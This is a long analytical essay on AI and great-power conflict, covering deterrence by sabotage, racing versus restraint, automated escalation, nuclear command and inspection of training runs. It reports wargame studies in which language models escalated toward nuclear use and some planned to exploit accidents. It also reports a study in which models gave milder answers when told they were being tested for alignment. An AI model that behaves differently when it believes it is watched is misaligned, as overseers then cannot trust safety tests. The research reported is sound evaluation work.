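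Critics also question what the threat would achieve. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had already pointed out that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on. Even if sabotage worked nine times out of ten, a state that persisted would still have a 10 percent chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would warn everyone else. They think the threat could still steer it away from the riskiest methods, such as recursion.

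They also reject the objection that sabotage may be anonymous, leaving nobody to punish. They say MAIM works by disabling projects in advance, and that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. That is true, but they leave out how the victim would respond. Mueller notes that a state may be very hard to deter if it thinks it can hide its attack. The threat of retaliation against its own AI projects might not deter it either, because a state that is losing the race would gladly sacrifice its weaker programme to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which would bring both sides closer to war.

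The lower steps of MAIM seem the most realistic, since states already spy on each other and hack each other's computers without going to war. If a state can set back a rival's project easily and with little risk of war, it has a reason to do so whether or not the rival does the same. So states are likely to interfere with each other's projects, but it doesn't follow that the threat of interference alone will stop them from racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. In any such series, a state also has to consider how its rival will respond later, which may make it more cautious.

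Mazarr would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then make such attacks less worthwhile by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI weapons, however fast AI develops. Mueller has warned that such protection can be expensive, and that an attacker will look for whatever remains exposed. Protection also conflicts with MAIM, which requires projects to stay visible and vulnerable.

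The choice between the two policies depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no state ever faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, states would have little reason to attack, and protecting data centres would remove most of that reason. But if the leading state could suddenly leap ahead, well-protected data centres would let it finish building superintelligence undisturbed, and its rivals might strike before the protection was complete.

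### Kreps's case for faster development

In her chapter of the RAND collection, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She disagrees with the common assumption that a faster race must be more dangerous, because the sooner this period ends, the fewer chances states have to misjudge each other.

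Kreps also expects AGI, once it exists, to help governments avoid mistakes. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect the world economy. If rivals used similar methods and assumptions, their forecasts might agree closely enough to give diplomats a common starting point. She proposes that governments and companies keep their own models, rather than share a single international system, and voluntarily adopt common formats and tests.

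Her argument assumes that states can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and how much computing power companies use. She admits that a state which hides its work could gain an advantage over one that does not. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because hurried developers neglect safety and security. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave much more time to speed up without rushing.

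When two states both expect to win, better information would help because at least one of them would learn that it was wrong. It would not solve the commitment problem, since in Fearon's example both states know every probability and all the losses war would bring, and they still fight. Faster progress could make that problem worse by shifting power more suddenly.

Reaching AGI sooner could still reduce the total risk of war by shortening the period of danger. If each year before AGI carried a 2 percent chance of war, the total risk would be 33 percent over 20 years and 10 percent over five. But if rushing raised the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total over five years would be 34 percent, about the same as over the original 20 years. Nobody has a good estimate of either yearly risk.

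## Whether automated forces make a crisis harder to stop

A preventive war starts because a government decides to fight now rather than later. A minor incident can also escalate into a war that neither side wanted, and machines that react within seconds may leave leaders less time to stop the escalation.

Specialists distinguish three kinds of escalation.

- Deliberate escalation is a choice to fight harder or more widely. In February 1917 Germany let its submarines sink neutral ships without warning, although its leaders knew that this would probably bring the United States into the war.
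- Inadvertent escalation, as NDU Press (2023) defines it, comes from an act that a state intended but did not mean to be escalatory. In autumn 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Washington expected China to stay out, but China saw a threat and sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers.
- Accidental escalation starts with something that nobody intended. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Union because its pilot had lost his bearings, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

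### A border incident between two robotic forces

Imagine two hostile states, East and West, that patrol a disputed border with drones. Both also have automatic air defences and software at headquarters that recommends what to do.

1. At 2:00 in the morning, one of West's unarmed surveillance drones loses its satellite signal and drifts two kilometres into East.
2. East's air-defence software labels it an attack drone. The officer on duty has 20 seconds to overrule the label. He has seen the software get hundreds of labels right, so he lets the battery fire.
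3. West has programmed its armed drones to destroy any launcher that fires on its aircraft. Half a minute later they do so, and kill four soldiers.
4. East's other batteries automatically switch on their radars and scatter to make themselves harder to hit. West's software counts active radars and moving launchers as signs of a coming attack.
5. At 2:06 the software warns West's general that East is about to attack, and recommends destroying the launchers first.

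The lack of time first affects the officer at East's battery. A jet-powered attack drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers almost three kilometres in 20 seconds, so the officer cannot wait for a second opinion.

The two states' software then interacts in a way that neither government planned. East's rule for shooting at intruders and West's rule for protecting its aircraft are each reasonable, but together they turn a lost signal into four deaths in about a minute. Nobody could have tested the combination, because each state keeps its rules secret. West's strike is also inadvertent escalation. West's government considered the rule defensive, but East sees an attack on its soil against soldiers guarding their airspace.

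West misreads a signal when East's batteries scatter. A commander who wanted to calm the crisis might have left his radars off, even if that put his launchers at some risk. Software written to protect the launchers would not do this unless someone had anticipated the need.

West's general must now decide how far to trust the warning. Suppose his software detects 90 percent of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless incidents. If only one incident in 100 precedes an attack, just 15 percent of the warnings are correct. Bad data would make this worse. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND feared commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. If the general strikes on a false warning, he will be escalating deliberately in response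 to an attack that East never planned.

West could have stopped the sequence by requiring a person to approve any strike across the border. Its army would have had reason to object, since a launcher can fire again or drive away while the person decides.

### The flash crash and the Patriot

People who worry about such sequences sometimes call them "flash wars", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the new risks that many expect from military AI. The name comes from the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. According to American regulators, its program adjusted the speed of its sales to the recent volume of trading, regardless of the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other within moments. This raised the volume,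 so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or 9 percent, below the previous day's close. Then the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Economists still argue about how much the fund's order mattered. A trader near London later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders, including some placed that day.

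In the crash, programs that each followed a sensible rule together produced a result nobody wanted. But the exchange could pause trading for both buyers and sellers, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In a war, no outside authority can pause both armies, and a missile strike can't be undone. However, war gives people more chances to intervene in some ways, because a drone takes minutes to reach its target and an army runs out of missiles.

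The American Patriot air-defence system provides an example from a real war. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew, with about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men on board. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had shown a missile that was not there. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

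Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mislabelled only one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms, nearly half as many as the real threats. Crews had trained mainly to stop missiles and were not expecting false alarms to be so common relative to real threats.

Neither incident led to escalation, because Britain and the United States were allies and could quickly find out what had happened. A third incident came closer to the imagined border clash. An American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar had locked onto him, and he fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt. The three incidents are good evidence that short decision times and misplaced trust can kill people. But they all happened in a war that had already begun and involved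 only one side's software, so they are weak evidence about whether two rivals' machines would start a war.

### Wargames with people

There has been no war between two largely autonomous forces, so researchers have turned to wargames, in which people act out a crisis. For RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues ran a wargame with autonomous systems on both sides. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. They called their work exploratory, and a single game can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen.

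A state that uses autonomous weapons to signal resolve must also convince its rival that they really are autonomous. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes Michael Horowitz's imagined version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading the island automatically fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow believes this, it knows that crossing means war, and the blockade may work better than one whose captains could lose their nerve. But Moscow might think Washington was bluffing. A software fault could also cause the American ships to sink a ship that had stayed outside the line.

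Robots can also make a crisis calmer. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether it matters if anyone is on board an aircraft when an enemy shoots it down. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

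All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. Those four preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, and fighter escorts for later flights. Seven teams is a very small sample. But if the type of aircraft made no difference, and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the group that lost a crew.

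Real governments have behaved in similar ways. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American navy drone worth $130 million in June 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack, but Trump had first approved air strikes and called them off shortly before they were due. The loss of an uncrewed aircraft therefore nearly caused a much larger clash.

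Lin-Greenberg thinks losing a drone causes less anger than losing a crewed aircraft and gives commanders less reason to destroy the weapon that shot it down. He says in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, published by the MIT Security Studies Program, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" because states can use them, and shoot them down, without starting wider military action. He accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a state with few drones.

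This restraint depends on nobody dying, so it should also apply to autonomous aircraft. In the imagined border incident, West might well have ignored the loss of its drone if a person had decided how to respond. But West's machines then killed four of East's soldiers, and nothing in Lin-Greenberg's experiment suggests that East would overlook that. His teams also dealt with a drone flown by people, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when software decides whether to shoot.

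Drones can also lead to more incidents, because leaders risk less by sending them. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that they make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The net effect depends on how many more incidents there are and how much less likely each is to escalate. If ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft each have a 3 percent chance of leading to a serious clash, the chance of at least one such clash that year is about 26 percent. Thirty drone incidents with a 1 percent chance each would carry about the same risk.

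Wong and colleagues found that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. A state that stations soldiers on an ally's border shows that it expects to be drawn into the fighting if they die. Robots may make that promise less convincing because the state cares less about losing them.

### Early simulations with language models

Researchers can use language models to run wargames far more often, and to study how a model might behave if an army used it for advice. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models each run an invented country. Most models escalated, some got into arms races, and a few used nuclear weapons. The escalation followed no predictable pattern. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts,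 and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Having a model play pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. The two studies remain useful mainly for their methods and for Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of the models with human players.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

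On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted simultaneously. Each side had 30 options, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne also included accidents in the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more violent. Only the model whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident. If each such action has a 10 percent chance of an accident, two states that each take ten have an 88 percent chance of at least one accident. Payne reports accidents in 86 percent of games.

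The table shows how often each model reached a given level in its games.

| Model | Nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95 percent of games. That figure includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's ladder, so a weapon may have exploded in somewhat fewer games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne explains in his main text that both GPT-5.2 cases were accidents, although he describes them as choices in some footnotes. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered several strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the game turned them into an attack on cities.

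No model chose any of the eight options that involved accommodation or withdrawal, from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, about 7 percent of their choices. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. In open-ended games it rarely went beyond nuclear signalling, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline it reached the level of nuclear use in every game and won three-quarters of them. Gemini's output had twice described GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini in the game. A model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may therefore escalate when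 time is short, as it would be in most crises that AI is supposed to help with.

The accidents made signals harder to read, as in the imagined border incident. Models could have admitted an accident in their public statements, but some planned to exploit it instead, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

The rules, however, penalised backing down. On each turn the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Every game had a winner, even after an all-out nuclear war, when a real winner could have expected to lose its own cities. The instructions also encouraged the models to use force. In one scenario they read that hesitation meant annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that backing down would make their allies defect. A person who took these instructions seriously might not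 have made concessions either.

Payne had no human players to compare with the models. Reid Pauly studied American wargames between 1958 and 1972 and found that the senior officials and officers who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This makes the models look more aggressive than people, but Pauly's players followed different rules and knew the officials who would read about their decisions.

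### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI released a test that covers more models and asks simpler questions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and has five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers produced 9,514 versions by putting different countries in the same situation and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

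The models chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of their answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use ranged from 8 percent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. All eight models nearly always advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and looks far more restrained in this one, partly because a model makes many decisions in each of Payne's games. A model that chose nuclear use in 2 percent of its decisions would do so at least once in a third of 20-turn games. But GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent of Payne's games, so his rules, deadlines and opponents probably account for much of the remaining difference.

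The rate of nuclear threats and use also varied with the country the model advised. Averaged over all the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because nuclear states have different policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by up to eight percentage points.

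A model's five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 percent of the escalation cases. In 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a conventional response or no escalation in others. An officer who asked such a model only once would not know that it might answer very differently if asked again. Consistent models aren't necessarily more restrained, since Google's Gemini was the most consistent of the eight in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

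### What the simulations can establish

Small changes in wording can greatly alter the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to start a war under various conditions. The average was 21. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and every model's score dropped. For most models, the factor with the most influence also changed, from the chance of winning to the number of civilian victims. A model could therefore pass a safety test if the prompt mentions the test, but give more warlike advice in a headquarters where the prompt has no such sentence. The average of 21 doesn't show the models' true willingness either, because the original prompt also affects their answers.

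The amount of detail in a scenario may also matter. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests models on decisions about military targets, notes that a more abstract simulation can involve less moral judgement. Both people and models may find it easier to choose a move labelled "limited nuclear use" than one whose description mentions burned children.

Most importantly, none of these models was commanding real forces. An army that used one would add its own instructions, secret data and safeguards, and its officers could reject the advice. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their scenarios, so their figures cannot show whether a model would make an officer more or less cautious. The best-supported finding is that models differ widely and that the same model often gives contradictory answers, which is a good reason to test any model in the exact system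 that will use it.

### Automating nuclear retaliation

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a state that fears losing its second-strike capability might be tempted to let machines retaliate automatically. An enemy could then no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the state's leaders or cutting their communications in the first minutes of an attack. Rendall and colleagues expect automated retaliation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

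The Soviet Union came close to fully automating nuclear retaliation. By the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles in Europe and on submarines could hit Moscow within about ten minutes. In 1985 it put into service a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand". According to the journalist David Hoffman, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it.

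Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet dead hand system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. On Hoffman's account, it is only a partial precedent, because people still made the final choice, though under terrible conditions. The system may even have made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, since his death would not prevent retaliation. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could hardly deter an enemy who did not know about it.

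AI makes new versions possible. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) describes Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon as one. After an American first strike, it would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and attack the coast. Because radio hardly works under water, the torpedo would have to avoid anti-submarine defences by itself.

An automated response can make its owner safer while endangering other countries. If, for example, it cut the yearly chance of a surprise attack on its owner from 0.3 to 0.1 percent but added a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a mistaken launch, the owner's yearly risk of nuclear war would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A third country outside the quarrel but within range of a mistaken launch would face a new risk of about 5 percent over 50 years.

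### Machine advice as a check on human error

Using AI to advise people on nuclear decisions might prevent some mistakes. Rendall and colleagues grant that AI could be more rational than a frightened leader. It does not get tired or want revenge, and it can compare data from many sensors faster than any staff officer. But they worry that it may overlook things people grasp intuitively, that it learns from data that contains human biases, and that an enemy could manipulate it.

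Both sides of this argument can cite the night of 26 September 1983. World Economic Forum (2018) describes how the word "Launch" appeared on a screen in a Soviet missile-warning bunker. The system soon reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would start a war with so few, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket engines. Petrov caught the machine's error, but another officer might have passed the warning on, and better software could have checked it against other sensors.

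Requiring a second, independent judgement before a warning goes to the leadership reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Suppose that an officer and a program each misclassify 10 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real attacks. If both must classify a warning as real, only 1 percent of false alarms get through, but so do only 81 percent of real warnings. The check is also much weaker if the officer sees the program's result first and agrees with it by default. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests that people may become less inclined to overtrust machines as they gain experience with them, but argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A state whose few missiles stand in silos that its enemy has already located may feel that it can't risk missing a warning,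 while a state with submarines that would survive an attack could still retaliate afterwards.

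## Whether rival states could agree to hold back

If rival states slowed down together, they would be less likely to neglect safety, start a preventive war or escalate a conflict by accident. Each state might still prefer to race, depending on what it believes about the dangers and about its rival.

### Two games

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Each values the present balance of power at 60, winning a race at 100, losing one at 10, and a disaster that would hit both, such as loss of control, at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race without a disaster is worth an average of 55.

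First, suppose both governments think the chance of disaster is 10 percent if one state races and 20 percent if both do. Each cell in the table gives the state's payoff and then its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 60, 60 | 9, 90 |
| State races | 90, 9 | 44, 44 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 90 by racing and only 60 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 44 by racing and 9 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 44 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each state would gain by breaking it.

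Now suppose both governments think that the chance of disaster is 50 percent if one state races and 60 percent if both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 60, 60 | 5, 50 |
| State races | 50, 5 | 22, 22 |

A state now does better by holding back if its rival does too, but racing is still better if the rival races. This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but with these numbers a state should hold back only if it is more than 63 percent sure that its rival will.

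Inspections can help in both games. In the trust dilemma, they reassure each state that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reduce the gain from cheating. If the rival notices at once and starts to race too, the cheater gets 44 instead of 90, which is less than the 60 it had while both held back. A state then gains from cheating, on average, only if the chance of the rival noticing in time is below about 65 percent.

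In many prisoner's dilemmas, such as trade disputes, states also cooperate because they can punish a cheat later. This threat works badly if premise 3 is true, because a state that has taken over the world doesn't have to fear punishment.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should see the situation as a trust dilemma. Those reasons depend on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care mainly about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but they think the assumptions lead to three dangers.

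- War. A rival that understood the project would see it as a threat to its existence and might attack. It would have no reason to if it did not understand the project, did not know about it, or expected to win the race itself. But the argument for racing assumes that governments do understand, and a project this large would be hard to hide. A rival can expect to win only if the race is close, in which case the leader cannot count on winning either.
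- Loss of control. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they think control would be hardest to keep during the sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires.
- Concentrated power. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

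To win, a state has to avoid all three. If each had a 20 percent chance of ruining the project, the state would succeed only 51 percent of the time, even if no rival finished first.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about survival. A state that only wants to be safe gains little by dominating a rival that is not racing, so it might value a secure peace at 95 instead of 60. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of disaster is above 5 percent. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore holds even when the chance of disaster is far below the 50 percent in the second table.

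But all of the assumptions are open to doubt. Superintelligence might only make its owner richer and its army better. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and the game would look more like a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the companies that give America its general lead in AI are also trying to build superintelligence.

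Governments might also understand the military value of superintelligence but not the danger. On a scale where disaster is 0 and winning is 100, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent will race unless it values peace at more than 99. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, President Trump called the technology almost entirely good at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but said it had some negative sides that required great care.

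The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and a race will start if just one of them thinks the danger is low. If one state thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and the other should then race too, even if it would much rather have held back.

Finally, a state might want to dominate others and not merely survive. Neither the United States nor China says it wants this, but each suspects the other of it, and there is little solid evidence about China's aims.

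### The case for racing

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous but still thinks the United States must build it first. He considers a safety treaty with China fanciful. When both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons, a state gained almost nothing by secretly building a few more, but breaking an AI agreement shortly before superintelligence arrived might give a state a decisive advantage. Each side would know this and fear that the other was about to break the agreement, so it would be least stable just before superintelligence arrived, when it was most needed.

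He also thinks a lead makes safety possible. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months to solve an alignment problem and still finish first, but one that is only two months ahead would lose. On this view, anything that slows the United States without slowing China makes the last stage of the race more dangerous.

People who distrust agreements can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors to check compliance. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

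American policy in late 2026 follows much of this reasoning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump met Xi to discuss AI risks. Washington is therefore trying to stay ahead while also talking to China, which is milder than the sprint Aschenbrenner wants.

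### Replies to the case for racing

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They think racing would make nuclear war and other catastrophes more likely and leave safety researchers too little time, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing with much less risk.

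To test their doubt about domination, suppose that in the first table winning is worth 70 instead of 100 and losing is worth 50 instead of 10. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 63, barely more than the 60 from mutual restraint. Because the winner gains less, a 15 percent chance of disaster would be enough to make restraint better.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI altogether. They point out that at most one country can win and that it may not be the United States. They recommend that the United States work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China into a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also two of this paper's three authors, so the two works do not independently support each other.

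Someone who favours racing can reply that these dangers arise whichever country races. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, American restraint leaves the danger of losing control in place and makes defeat certain. In the second table, a state facing a rival that races gets 22 by racing and 5 by holding back, even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not. Critics therefore have to show that restraint would be mutual, as well as that a race would be terrible.

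That reply is sound, but it doesn't justify refusing to negotiate. The leading state can offer inspections while its companies keep working, and it loses little if the rival refuses. A lead also doesn't make anyone safer unless the state uses it to improve safety. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth claimed that the United States was ahead but still told officials to accept more risk.

### What inspectors could check

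Missiles are large, need special factories and have to fly in tests that other countries can watch. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Each side also kept inspectors at the gate of a missile plant in the other's country for years. Large drones need runways and hangars, so inspectors could count many of them too. But a workshop can assemble small attack drones from parts that hobbyists buy, so nobody could count the millions in use in Ukraine.

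Weapon software is the hardest to inspect, because a software change may be enough to let a drone fire without permission. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2013) suggested checking attacks afterwards. An army would record each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, then calculate a short code from the record and hand over the code at the time. If an attack looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the record and check whether it still matched the code. This could show that someone had approved a particular attack, but not that the drone lacked an autonomous mode that could be used in a later war.

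Large training runs are easier to monitor than software but harder to monitor than missiles. A hundred thousand advanced chips need around 140 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and only a few companies can make such chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would then check the snapshots from a sample of chips against the training the company had declared.

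If a secret run used 1 percent of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. That is well above the 65 percent that would deter cheating in the first game. But inspectors can check only the chips they know about, and smugglers have already moved restricted chips into China.

The limit would also have to keep falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. An agreement based on counting chips could therefore work for some years, but probably not for decades.

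Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, two conditions under which inspections have worked before. Their description doesn't fit 2026, when companies develop the most capable models partly in the same data centres that serve their customers, though it might fit a secret government project.

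Inspections can also reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that states often reject arms control because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also help a rival plan an attack. Inspections of AI might also reveal enough for a rival to copy the model. Engineers could reduce the problem with devices that report only whether a rule has been broken. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor agreements, though both sides would first have to trust it.

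### Treaties that failed and treaties that held

Ted Greenwood concluded in *Why Military Technology Is Difficult to Restrain* (1990) that treaties had rarely stopped a technology that a state really wanted. For example, the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries wanted multiple warheads, and the American warhead total more than doubled during the 1970s.

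The law professor John McGinnis was just as pessimistic about AI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that a global agreement to give up AI weapons would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and that AI research was even easier to hide. He wanted the American government to fund work on AI that would be friendly to people, so that it would be developed before unfriendly AI.

Some agreements have done better than this suggests:

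- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences for 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Both countries feared that defences would make the other build more missiles, and satellites could see the large radars that such defences needed.
- Since 1967 a treaty has banned nuclear weapons in orbit. No state is known to have put one there, although American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.
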